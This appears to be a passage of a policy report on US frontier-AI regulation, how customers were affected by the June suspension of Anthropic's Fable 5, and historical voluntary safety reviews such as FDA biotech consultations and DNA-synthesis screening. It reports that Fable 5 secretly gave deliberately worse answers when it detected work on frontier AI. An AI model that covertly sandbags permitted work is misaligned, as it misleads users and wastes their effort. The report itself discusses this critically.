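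Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and possibly its next chair, has proposed more demanding rules. Under the framework she published in October, a developer could not release a covered model until independent auditors had verified that the developer meets federal safeguards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that government and outside experts would also test models continuously. Continuous testing would cover changes in an AI agent's behaviour after release, which a single 30-day review would miss.

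Much of the argument in the House is about state law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. In their summary, the sponsors name the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that states could keep rules stricter than the federal ones. For example, if the federal law required an audit every year, her version would let a state keep a rule requiring one every six months, which the July text would block. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

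Technology companies want a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. States passed 131 of them in 2025, and very few concern catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the estimate is weak evidence against letting California require a safety framework.

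*Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on LessWrong, calls it a "bold bet" to replace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the ban on state rules in place, developers would be bound by neither set of rules. Congress could guard against this by making the ban lapse if the duties are struck down.

### Why require it?

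A compulsory review covers developers that would otherwise refuse. Gottheimer presents this as a matter of security. When he announced his bill, he promised that it "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The FRONTIER Act would also cover open-weight developers, which the administration's August framework exempted. The bill lists the release of model weights as an example of a change calling for a new risk assessment.

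The FRONTIER Act would still cover only developers above its computing threshold, and it would be hard to enforce against some foreign companies. A foreign company that sells to Americans would fall under the Act's definition if it used enough computing power, but it could ignore the fines if it had no American assets or business worth protecting. The threshold could also become outdated, because engineers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. The bill allows officials only to raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

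Supporters also argue that a legal duty is fairer to careful companies, since a developer loses little by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. But this is true only if their reviews take about the same time. Under the American AI Security Act, one developer might finish in 30 days while another waits 60, which would put the second at the same disadvantage as a developer that volunteered for review alone. A fixed waiting period for everyone would be fairer, though it would sometimes delay a model that testers had already finished testing.

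The third argument is that companies can't withdraw from a law as they can from a promise. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Associated Press in December that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why he "cannot be trusted" and why Congress has to act. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits, gave the AP a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's character. More powerful models are harder to oversee, and their behavior is getting harder to explain. Outsiders will therefore need more access over time, but companies will probably give them less as the findings become more awkward.

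A law makes a company's promise credible only to the extent that the law specifies what the promise must contain. SB 53 requires a company to follow a framework that it wrote itself, so a company with a vague framework can comply easily. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary could still set them low, and would report to a Commerce Secretary who might dislike regulation.

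### Why not?

Legislation takes a long time to affect developers. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 28 December, to write the main rules. Developers would not have to publish their frameworks until 1 July 2028 at the earliest. A new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, so this would happen about seven times in that year. Voluntary agreements can start within weeks, and CAISI's agreements have changed with the administration's priorities.

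However, lawmakers can leave the technical details to officials, who can revise them faster than Congress can revise a law. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements at least once a year. Waiting also has a drawback, because a bill that passes only after a disaster will have been written in a hurry.

There are also too few people who can do the testing. Under a voluntary scheme, reviewers can cope with the shortage by examining only the most worrying models, but under a mandatory one they have to examine every model it covers or let some through. Suppose the NSA could complete ten reviews in a quarter and developers submitted 14 models. Under the American AI Security Act, developers could legally release the other four without a finished review once their deadlines had passed. If the deadline were removed, developers would face indefinite delays instead.

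The FRONTIER Act would address this by requiring large developers to hire outside auditors and verifiers at their own expense. That should attract more people into the work, but many of those with the right experience have worked at the companies they would examine. The bill would bar financial ties between developers and auditors beyond payment for the work, verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they are independent. Two California bills address the same problem. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 provided for officially recognised bodies that would certify models.

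Mandatory rules may also make companies less candid. An engineer who would tell a friendly government tester about a strange result may say nothing if a lawyer has warned that the conversation could lead to a fine of $1 million a day. In voluntary schemes, companies give testers models with safeguards removed and sometimes have their own experts explain them. Some of that help might disappear under mandatory rules. But developers in voluntary schemes also have reasons to hide bad news, as the treatment of Anthropic suggested to its rivals.

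A well-drafted law can reduce the problem by punishing companies for concealing incidents rather than for having them, and by protecting employees who speak up. The June draft in Congress had strong whistleblower protections, according to the LessWrong critique, but the FRONTIER Act dropped them. An employee could report a danger to the Under Secretary through the bill's confidential channel and still be fired for it. This seems to be one of the easier faults to correct, since the sponsors have already written the missing text.

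Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so rules may protect large companies from competition. The proposals try to avoid this by putting the heaviest duties on the biggest spenders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that spent $200 million on development would have to publish a report if it trained a large enough model, but it would not need an annual audit. A growing company that approaches $1 billion in spending would still have to pay for a framework and an audit at the same time, though these would probably cost very little compared with the $1 billion. A compulsory wait before release could hurt more, because a young company with one product earns nothing from its next model while it waits.

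Courts may also strike down some of the rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission has since proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress. No court had settled the question by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was mainly about discrimination, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled.

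A federal statute would remove the conflict between state and federal authority, but companies could still object that it violates their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer might argue that having to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk similarly forces it to give an opinion on a controversial subject. California could answer that test results and security practices are facts about a product. The objection is weaker against a duty to give a model to government testers in confidence, because the developer doesn't have to say anything to the public.

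## Effects on companies that use frontier models

Most companies that depend on frontier AI pay a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model rather than train their own, and build their products on it. A review of a few developers therefore affects when many other companies get a new model. For example, a hypothetical hospital software supplier with 60 employees uses a frontier model in its main product to draft discharge summaries, which doctors then check. Its programmers use the same model to look for flaws in their code. Each time the supplier changes models, it spends six weeks making sure the summaries are still accurate.

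### Waiting for a new model

The developer in the earlier example gave officials access on 30 January, trusted partners on 1 March and the public on 1 May. The supplier got the model that day, finished its checks on 12 June and only then put the model into its product, 133 days after officials first got access. The government's review took 30 of those days, the partner stage 61 and the supplier's own checks 42.

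The supplier can plan for its own checks and for a review of at most 30 days. It can't plan for the partner stage, because the order sets no length for it and the known cases differ widely. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. Anthropic offered a Mythos model to selected partners in April, before the June order existed, and released Fable 5, its first widely available model of that class, about two months later. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that some AI companies held back their most advanced models so that partners could repair their systems first. The supplier would therefore have faced some of this wait even without government review.

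The supplier may not know that a review is under way. The threshold for coverage is classified, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the government could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues advise companies against product plans that assume an unreleased model will be available on launch day.

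Hayes and colleagues also note that a delay usually hits all customers at once, so it doesn't change which of them is ahead. A delay matters more to a company waiting for a fix. If the current model sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names and the next version doesn't, the company has to keep its workaround for up to another month. The order doesn't specify whether a corrected version of a covered model needs a new review.

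### A rival with early access

Suppose a competitor is a trusted partner that gets the model on 1 March and finishes the same six weeks of checks on 12 April. If the developer lets partners use the model in products straight away, the competitor can start 61 days before the first supplier. If partners have to wait for the general release on 1 May, the competitor can still start six weeks before the first supplier.

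The advantage of early access depends on what partners may do with the model. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity, and a rival with access on those terms could use the model to repair its code but not to draft discharge summaries. The order is less restrictive, because it says early access should protect critical infrastructure and also promote "secure innovation", a goal that could cover new products. Even narrow access would let the rival tell hospitals that a frontier model had already searched its software for flaws.

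The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. The order also offers rural hospitals help with cybersecurity tools, but it doesn't mention the companies that write hospitals' software. A hospital that tests its systems with a frontier model might find a serious flaw in a supplier's program, but usually only the supplier can fix it. Hospitals would therefore lose much of the benefit of getting the model early if their suppliers didn't get it too.

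### The June shutdown as customers met it

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June is the best test so far of what happens when customers suddenly lose a model. The newsletter aicentral reports in *Grounded* that less than five hours after the government's letter arrived, programs that called either model got an error message directing them to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. A feature that relied on Fable 5 would have stopped working until somebody changed the software, unless the company had already set it to switch to another model.

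Anthropic's other models kept working. From the start, Fable 5's safeguards had sent many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. A hospital-software company testing Fable 5 might therefore have been getting some of its answers from Opus 4.8 before the shutdown.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited the damage. The supplier in the example would have been in its first week of checks, with the old model still running in its product. It would have lost three days of testing and a tool its programmers liked. Greenberg Traurig identified companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model as more exposed. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reported that paying customers who had upgraded after 9 June could cancel before 20 June for a partial refund.

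Trusted partners also lost access when Mythos 5 went offline the same evening, including organisations that were using it to defend their networks. Some of them got it back five days before Fable 5 returned.

There is little evidence of serious harm to customers. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes several worried executives and politicians but names no company whose service failed. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but did not say which ones. Business Standard reports that developers and companies in India had only recently begun experimenting with it, yet quotes Ashish Tandon, the founder of Indusface, as saying that customers already "ran in production" on it. After three days, customers seem more likely to have been experimenting with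 the model than running finished products on it.

A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more damage. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research organisation, told Willing that essential services could stop without notice or a right of appeal. The government showed in June that it can do this, but the episode gave no evidence of how a hospital would cope.

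### Backup models, contracts and passports

Steptoe, another law firm, concluded that a company should not let anything critical depend on a single model. In June, customers didn't need a second developer because an older model from the same developer was available. Moving to another developer's newest model might not have helped, since within two weeks officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A second developer matters more if the government acts against the first developer as a whole, or if that developer goes out of business.

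A backup also has to be ready in advance. If the supplier had started checking a substitute on 12 June, it would have finished on 24 July, more than three weeks after Fable 5 came back. If keeping a tested backup costs $60,000 a year and an 18-day outage would cost $300,000, the backup pays for itself when the chance of such an outage is above 20% a year. Because a backup also protects against ordinary technical failures and price rises, it would be worth keeping at lower odds.

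Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every place where their software calls a frontier model, including calls made through other vendors' products, because a vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model. Before switching models, they should check their promises to customers, their rules on handling data and any requirement to validate the new model. They should also record when access stopped and which model took over. With hospital software, a doctor investigating a wrong summary may need this record to find out which model wrote it.

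Hayes and colleagues recommend that customer contracts allow for delays. The supplier could promise hospitals a working summary tool without promising a particular model, and reserve the right to substitute another model that it has tested. A hospital could reasonably ask for notice of the change. Hayes and colleagues also expect that voluntary standards may be written into procurement rules. A hospital might then ask whether a model had gone through the federal review, and the supplier might not know, because developers don't have to disclose it.

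Greenberg Traurig's hardest advice to follow was that companies should work out which of their users were foreign nationals, including people who reached a model indirectly through other software. A supplier of hospital software does not know the nationality of a doctor who clicks a button to draft a summary. The model's developer knows even less, because it sees only requests from the supplier's account. The hospital could ask its staff, but treating employees differently by citizenship can break American employment law. A small supplier would probably do what Anthropic did and switch the model off for everyone.

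### When changing a model makes a company its developer

The supplier may want to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples such as good discharge summaries. In the European Union, a customer that does enough extra training becomes a developer with legal duties. Guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

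The supplier is far below this threshold. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of text. An open-weight model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰. The supplier would need to do more than 3,300 times as much training for the Commission to consider it the model's developer. A supplier that only writes instructions for the model or gives it documents to consult does no training.

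A company that crosses the threshold must document its changes. If the model has systemic risk, the company also has stricter duties to test it and report incidents. Separate EU rules cover some AI in medical products, regardless of who trained the underlying model.

Computing power is convenient to measure but is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and a company that did this would stay far below the Commission's computing threshold. A threshold low enough to cover that company would also cover thousands of companies that fine-tune models to write better summaries. A rule against removing safeguards would address the problem more directly.

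The main duties of the California and New York laws don't apply to the supplier because its revenue is far too small. California also counts the computing power that a company has itself used, so the supplier doesn't inherit the original developer's total. Executive Order 14409 has no exemption for small companies, so one could in principle come under it by training a model, though the framework reportedly applies only to leading closed models.

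### Start-ups with models of their own

A start-up that trains its own model has a harder decision than the supplier does. It can ask the government whether the model counts as covered, but the order sets no deadline for the answer. If the model is not covered, the start-up can release it without worrying about the review. If it is covered, the start-up has to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms the White House has not published.

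Waiting is also more expensive for a start-up than for a large developer, which keeps selling its existing models during the review. If a start-up spends $3 million a month and has $36 million left, a 30-day review uses up a twelfth of its remaining money before the new model has earned anything. The start-up therefore has good reason to ask for a shorter review, which the order allows.

Before handing anything over, the start-up could ask officials to state in writing their confidentiality rules, who will receive copies of the model, when officials will delete those copies, and which other agencies will see the results. It could also decline, though after June it might worry about how officials would treat it later. Publishing this part of the framework would help start-ups most, because large developers can get answers at the White House.

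Start-ups also depend on the large developers and can be hurt by their restrictions. Page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately worse answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on building frontier AI models. A start-up using Fable 5 to improve its training code could have spent days following bad advice. Aicentral says Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to tell users when the model did this, but kept the restriction.

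### The clearinghouse

Companies outside the review can still benefit from what others find. If a trusted partner discovers a flaw in a free software library that the supplier also uses, the library's maintainers can repair it for everyone. The clearinghouse that Trump's June order required is meant to speed this up. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said it had already begun receiving reports of flaws, but gave no figures.

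Reports of flaws go through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle is supposed to confirm that each flaw is real, remove duplicates, decide which are most urgent and send the reports to the companies that can fix them. The White House wouldn't name the participants, but they include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that it was still unclear three days after the launch how a private company could join.

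Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September, about ten times the usual monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes the volume to AI-assisted bug hunting. Microsoft's total for the year had passed 4,000 by then, but CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those that attackers were using. A hospital with two IT staff would benefit greatly from someone who could reliably pick out the few that matter.

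Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that Gold Eagle could do all this. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, thought private companies were already doing the job well. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the money for enough analysts, and that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. She still saw value in a well-run clearinghouse that checked reports before they reached software maintainers. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it, which is the part of the work a hospital or small supplier can least easily do for itself.

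Joining Gold Eagle also carries some legal risk. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats from certain lawsuits and regulatory action, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* therefore advised companies to check whether contracts or other policies would protect them. A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle still has its usual duty to report an attack.

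Faster patch releases can also leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off for a time. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they can now use AI to build an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes. If a hospital installs a patch three weeks after its release, attackers have those three weeks to exploit the flaw. Gold Eagle would do more for such hospitals by helping them install urgent patches than by finding more flaws.

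### Test results a buyer could use

The supplier would gain more directly from published test results, especially since it can't afford a team of specialist testers. The NSA's cyber score would be of limited use even if public. The supplier would want to know whether someone could trick the model by hiding instructions in a patient's file, or whether an AI agent stays within its permissions. CAISI published some information of this kind about DeepSeek's models in 2025.

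Published results would spare buyers some repeated work, but they would not replace the supplier's six weeks of checks, because government testers are unlikely to measure the accuracy of discharge summaries. The results would also need to specify the exact version tested, because a buyer relying on an early June test of Fable 5 could have misjudged the version that returned in July with stricter safeguards.

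### Do buyers turn to open-weight models?

Delays alone give a company little reason to switch from closed models to open-weight ones, because open-weight models trail by several months. A company that fears suddenly losing access to a closed model has a stronger reason to run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then have to pay for and secure those computers itself.

The available figures don't measure how much either concern has changed buyers' behaviour. OpenRouter's data show which models customers use but not why. The reasons companies gave the House committees, such as cost and performance, don't isolate either concern. Hospitals may also prefer open-weight models because they can keep patient records on their own systems.

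A better test would be whether companies that were using Fable 5 on 12 June moved more of their work to open-weight models over the following months than similar companies that weren't using it. The large cloud companies have some of the necessary data. Researchers would have to count backups separately, because a company that installed an open-weight model as a backup because of the shutdown may hardly use it.

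## Past voluntary reviews of new products

US agencies were running voluntary safety reviews of new products long before anyone asked them to test an AI model. Nearly every developer of a genetically modified crop has gone through one. Makers of food ingredients could submit their products to the same agency, but probably did so for fewer than half. These two schemes and three others help explain why companies volunteer for review when they could legally refuse.

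### Genetically modified plants

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers consultations on food from genetically modified plants under a policy it published in 1992. The developer does its own testing, mainly by comparing the new food with the ordinary version of the crop, and sends FDA a summary of the results. FDA's scientists ask about anything that worries them. When they have no more questions, the agency says so in a letter. The letter isn't an approval, and a developer can sell the food without the letter. The developer is responsible for the food's safety either way.

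FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* says the agency completed its first consultation in 1994 and that developers "routinely participate" before they sell food from a new genetically engineered plant. Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019) reports 184 consultations by April 2019, or about eight a year. The claim of near-complete participation is FDA's own, but a new crop would have been hard to hide. Developers generally needed the Department of Agriculture's permission for field trials, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates plants that make their own pesticide, so FDA could learn about upcoming crops from those two agencies.

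FDA also had legal power over developers that skipped the consultation. If a genetic change puts a new substance into a food, that substance may count as a food additive, which nobody can lawfully sell without FDA's approval, according to a guide for developers from the seed industry's trade association (ASTA 2026). FDA could later decide that a developer's food contained an unapproved additive and take action against the food after farmers had planted the seed. A developer can remove most of that risk by doing some paperwork and waiting for the consultation to finish.

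Buyers gave developers another reason to take part. Grain companies mix the harvests of many farms, so one variety not cleared for food can contaminate a large shipment. In 2000, StarLink, a maize that EPA had allowed only in animal feed, was found in taco shells. Food companies recalled their products, and some foreign customers temporarily stopped buying American maize. After that, grain buyers had good reason to avoid any variety that regulators had not cleared for people to eat. Buyers can look up a variety in FDA's public list, *Final Biotechnology Consultations*, which records the crop and the new trait for each completed consultation.

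FDA proposed in January 2001 to require developers to notify it 120 days before selling a genetically engineered food, but it never finished the rule. The rule would have changed little in practice because nearly all developers were already taking part in its voluntary consultations.

Genome editing, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding foreign ones, may be a harder test for the voluntary scheme. One early developer, Calyxt, consulted FDA about a soybean it had edited to be high in oleic acid. FDA now recommends a full consultation for edited plants that are more likely to raise safety questions and a simpler meeting for the rest, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Guidance on Voluntary Premarket Engagement*. But the Department of Agriculture has treated many edited plants as outside its permit rules, so FDA may find it harder to notice a developer that doesn't consult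 it.

### Food ingredients that companies judge for themselves

The 1958 law that requires approval for food additives exempts substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. The exemption suits vinegar and salt, but companies also use it for new ingredients. In principle the standard is as strict as the one for additives. There must be a reasonable certainty of no harm, the safety data must be public, and qualified experts must generally agree that the substance is safe. But a company can decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies and start selling it without telling anyone.

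FDA (1997) proposed a system of voluntary notices. The agency filed the first notice in 1998 and made the system permanent in 2016. A company submits its evidence, and FDA replies either that it has no questions or that the evidence is insufficient. The company can also ask FDA to stop evaluating the notice.

*Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis that FDA published in August 2026, reports that companies had filed 1,309 notices by March 2025 and that FDA had finished with 1,215 of them. FDA had no questions about 961 and found the evidence insufficient for 23. In the other 231 cases, the company had asked FDA to stop its review. These withdrawals were about ten times as common as rejections. A company that expects a rejection can withdraw its notice, and withdrawing does not in itself take the ingredient off the market.

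Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have not reported to FDA. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with people in the food industry, estimated that there were about 1,000 in human food. FDA uses this as its low estimate, assumes a high estimate of 3,000 for human and animal food together, and uses the midpoint of 2,000. With the midpoint, companies notified the agency of about 40% of their ingredients, compared with 57% under the low estimate and 30% under the high one.

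The calculation leaves out 1,740 flavour substances that a trade association's expert panel has judged to be GRAS. Counting them as ingredients without a notice would lower the share to 26%. However, the association publishes its panel's conclusions, so these substances aren't secret.

Companies that file a notice often do so for their customers. AgFunderNews' *GRAS overhaul* reports that many large food manufacturers are reluctant to buy an ingredient without a "no questions" letter. A company may also have respectable reasons not to file. Amaru Sanchez, a lawyer at Akin, told AgFunderNews that FDA takes about a year or more to evaluate a notice, and that a company that keeps improving its manufacturing process may not want to return to the agency after each change. But the consultant George Burdock said he had seen safety decisions that consisted of a two-paragraph memo, often signed by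 the company's owner or a local chemistry professor.

When a company does not take part in the voluntary scheme, FDA may learn about a dangerous ingredient only after people have become ill. In 2022, for example, hundreds of people reported illness after eating a frozen meal that contained tara flour. FDA then evaluated the flour and concluded in 2024 that it was not generally recognized as safe (GRAS).

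In March 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the agency to explore ending this self-approval. FDA proposed a rule in August 2026 that would require a notice for each new GRAS use, with some exceptions. A full notice takes a company about 180 hours to prepare. For ingredients already on sale, companies would have a year to send a shorter form that identifies the ingredient and its uses. The shorter form takes about 31.5 hours. FDA expects 98 notices a year on top of the 112 it now receives voluntarily, and estimates the rule would cost a total of about $10.5 million a year.

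Although the proposal would make notices mandatory, a company could start selling an ingredient before submitting one and continue while FDA reviewed it, according to *Self-GRAS No More*, a note by the law firm AGG. Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) objects that food containing an ingredient without a notice could stay on the market. FDA would only treat the missing notice as one factor in deciding which ingredients to examine later. Peter Lurie, who heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, told AgFunderNews that a requirement is not mandatory if it is not enforced.

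The FDA may not have the power to demand notices. It acknowledged in 2016 that Congress had not expressly given it that authority, and lawyers expect companies to challenge the rule in court.

New York's legislature passed a bill that would have made companies report their self-approved ingredients to the state, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. One reason she gave was FDA's proposed rule, which is still unfinished, according to National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Vetoes New York GRAS Disclosure Bill* (2026). For now, companies in New York do not have to report these ingredients to the state or federal government.

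### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, and may behave differently from the same chemical in bulk. EPA lacked the data to assess their risks, so in January 2008 it launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. For the basic part, companies had six months to submit what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards and uses, and to describe how they protected people from it. For the in-depth part, companies would sponsor new tests.

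EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff spoke about the programme at over 30 meetings. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations had responded by the July deadline. By 8 December, 29 had responded, reporting on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to take part in the testing.

To find out what it was missing, EPA compared these reports with a database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products. It identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Participants had reported on 28 of them, or 31%. The reports indicated commercial production for only 15 of these and covered research for the rest.

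The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, calculated a much lower participation rate in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), finding that companies had reported on less than 10% of more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in commercial production. The two figures differ because one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. If a change in size can make a material more toxic, a report on one form provides little information about the others, and the lower figure may be the better guide.

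EPA most needed to understand the materials' toxicity and what happens to them in the environment, but very few reports included studies of either. Most did describe the materials and their uses. Companies had claimed some of the information as confidential, which limited what EPA could publish.

Companies had little to gain from joining, and some took on a legal risk that they could have avoided by not reporting. EPA noticed that 18 of the reported materials might legally be new chemicals, and companies must notify the agency before manufacturing new chemicals commercially. Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) suggested that several participants would be relieved to read EPA's disclaimer that its findings were not official policy.

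When EPA's programme launched, the law firm WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008) told companies that the data could become the basis for future regulation. It also argued that the industry had a common interest in the programme's success, since EPA would otherwise act on anecdote and speculation. But a company could benefit from that success without reporting anything itself. The companies that volunteered for testing included Unidym and SouthWest NanoTechnologies, both specialists in carbon nanotubes. Public confidence in nanotubes may have mattered more to them than to a large chemical company with many other products.

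In its interim report, EPA said that the programme "can be considered successful", but also that many of the gaps in its data remained and that the agency was considering using its legal powers. It did so eight years later, in January 2017, when it issued a rule requiring manufacturers and processors to report once on each distinct nanomaterial, including its production volume, its uses and any existing health and safety data. They had a year from August 2017, when the rule took effect, to report on existing materials, and had to report on new ones before production. The rule exempted small companies. It addressed the low participation in the basic part of the programme but not the lack of toxicity studies, because it did not require any new tests.

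### Recombinant DNA research

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources, usually so that a microbe will make something useful. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments until scientists understood the dangers. A conference at Asilomar in California followed in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by risk and set a level of physical containment for each. A committee at the researcher's institution checked most of the work, and the riskiest experiments needed approval from NIH.

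Universities had to follow the NIH guidelines because NIH could withdraw their grants if they didn't. The guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that takes NIH money for such research, including privately funded work. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after he tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980.

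Private companies without NIH funding could ignore NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the guidelines to industry, but passed none. Some local governments passed their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies, in 1977. In 1980, NIH began letting companies submit their plans for review voluntarily, with protection for trade secrets.

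Some important companies took part in voluntary review. Eli Lilly, which was preparing to make human insulin in bacteria, asked NIH to approve production in batches larger than the guidelines' limit of ten litres. Companies probably had several reasons to take part, including the bills in Congress, local laws, their work with universities and the risk of being sued after an accident. No one can calculate what share of companies took part, because those that stayed out didn't have to tell NIH they were doing recombinant DNA work.

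Congress never turned the guidelines into a general law. As experiments went ahead without causing the disasters some had feared, NIH relaxed the rules in stages. In 1986 the White House set out how FDA, EPA and the Department of Agriculture would regulate biotechnology products, mostly under existing laws. Companies then faced penalties, and that same year EPA fined Advanced Genetic Sciences for testing modified bacteria on trees on its roof without permission.

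This is often remembered as a success for voluntary restraint, and the safety record was good. But the guidelines may not have contributed much to that record, since many of the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had thought. The guidelines were also compulsory for most of the researchers doing the early work.

### Made-to-order DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence they specify. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Several of the largest suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen to a common standard. The consortium itself has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but this doesn't show how many suppliers are outside the consortium.

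The members had good commercial reasons to join, since screening costs little compared with the damage to a company's name if a terrorist used DNA it had sold. But a supplier that doesn't screen can fill orders faster and more cheaply, and a customer who wanted to avoid screening would look for one. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, published in September 2026, reports that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China and warns that one poorly regulated supplier could defeat the system for everyone. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that tests have also found weaknesses in the screening software, which its makers then repaired.

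The US government has moved towards mandatory screening by attaching conditions to research funding. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework directing federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to add enforcement to the framework and work out how to cover buyers without federal funding. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026. Over the next 340 days, it will phase in a requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from officially approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

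Suppliers that want to sell to American universities will therefore have to screen, but those with other customers can continue as before, and so can their customers. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that only Congress can close this gap.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, has been before the Senate since January. It would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Providers would undergo audits, and an organisation that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $750,000 (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

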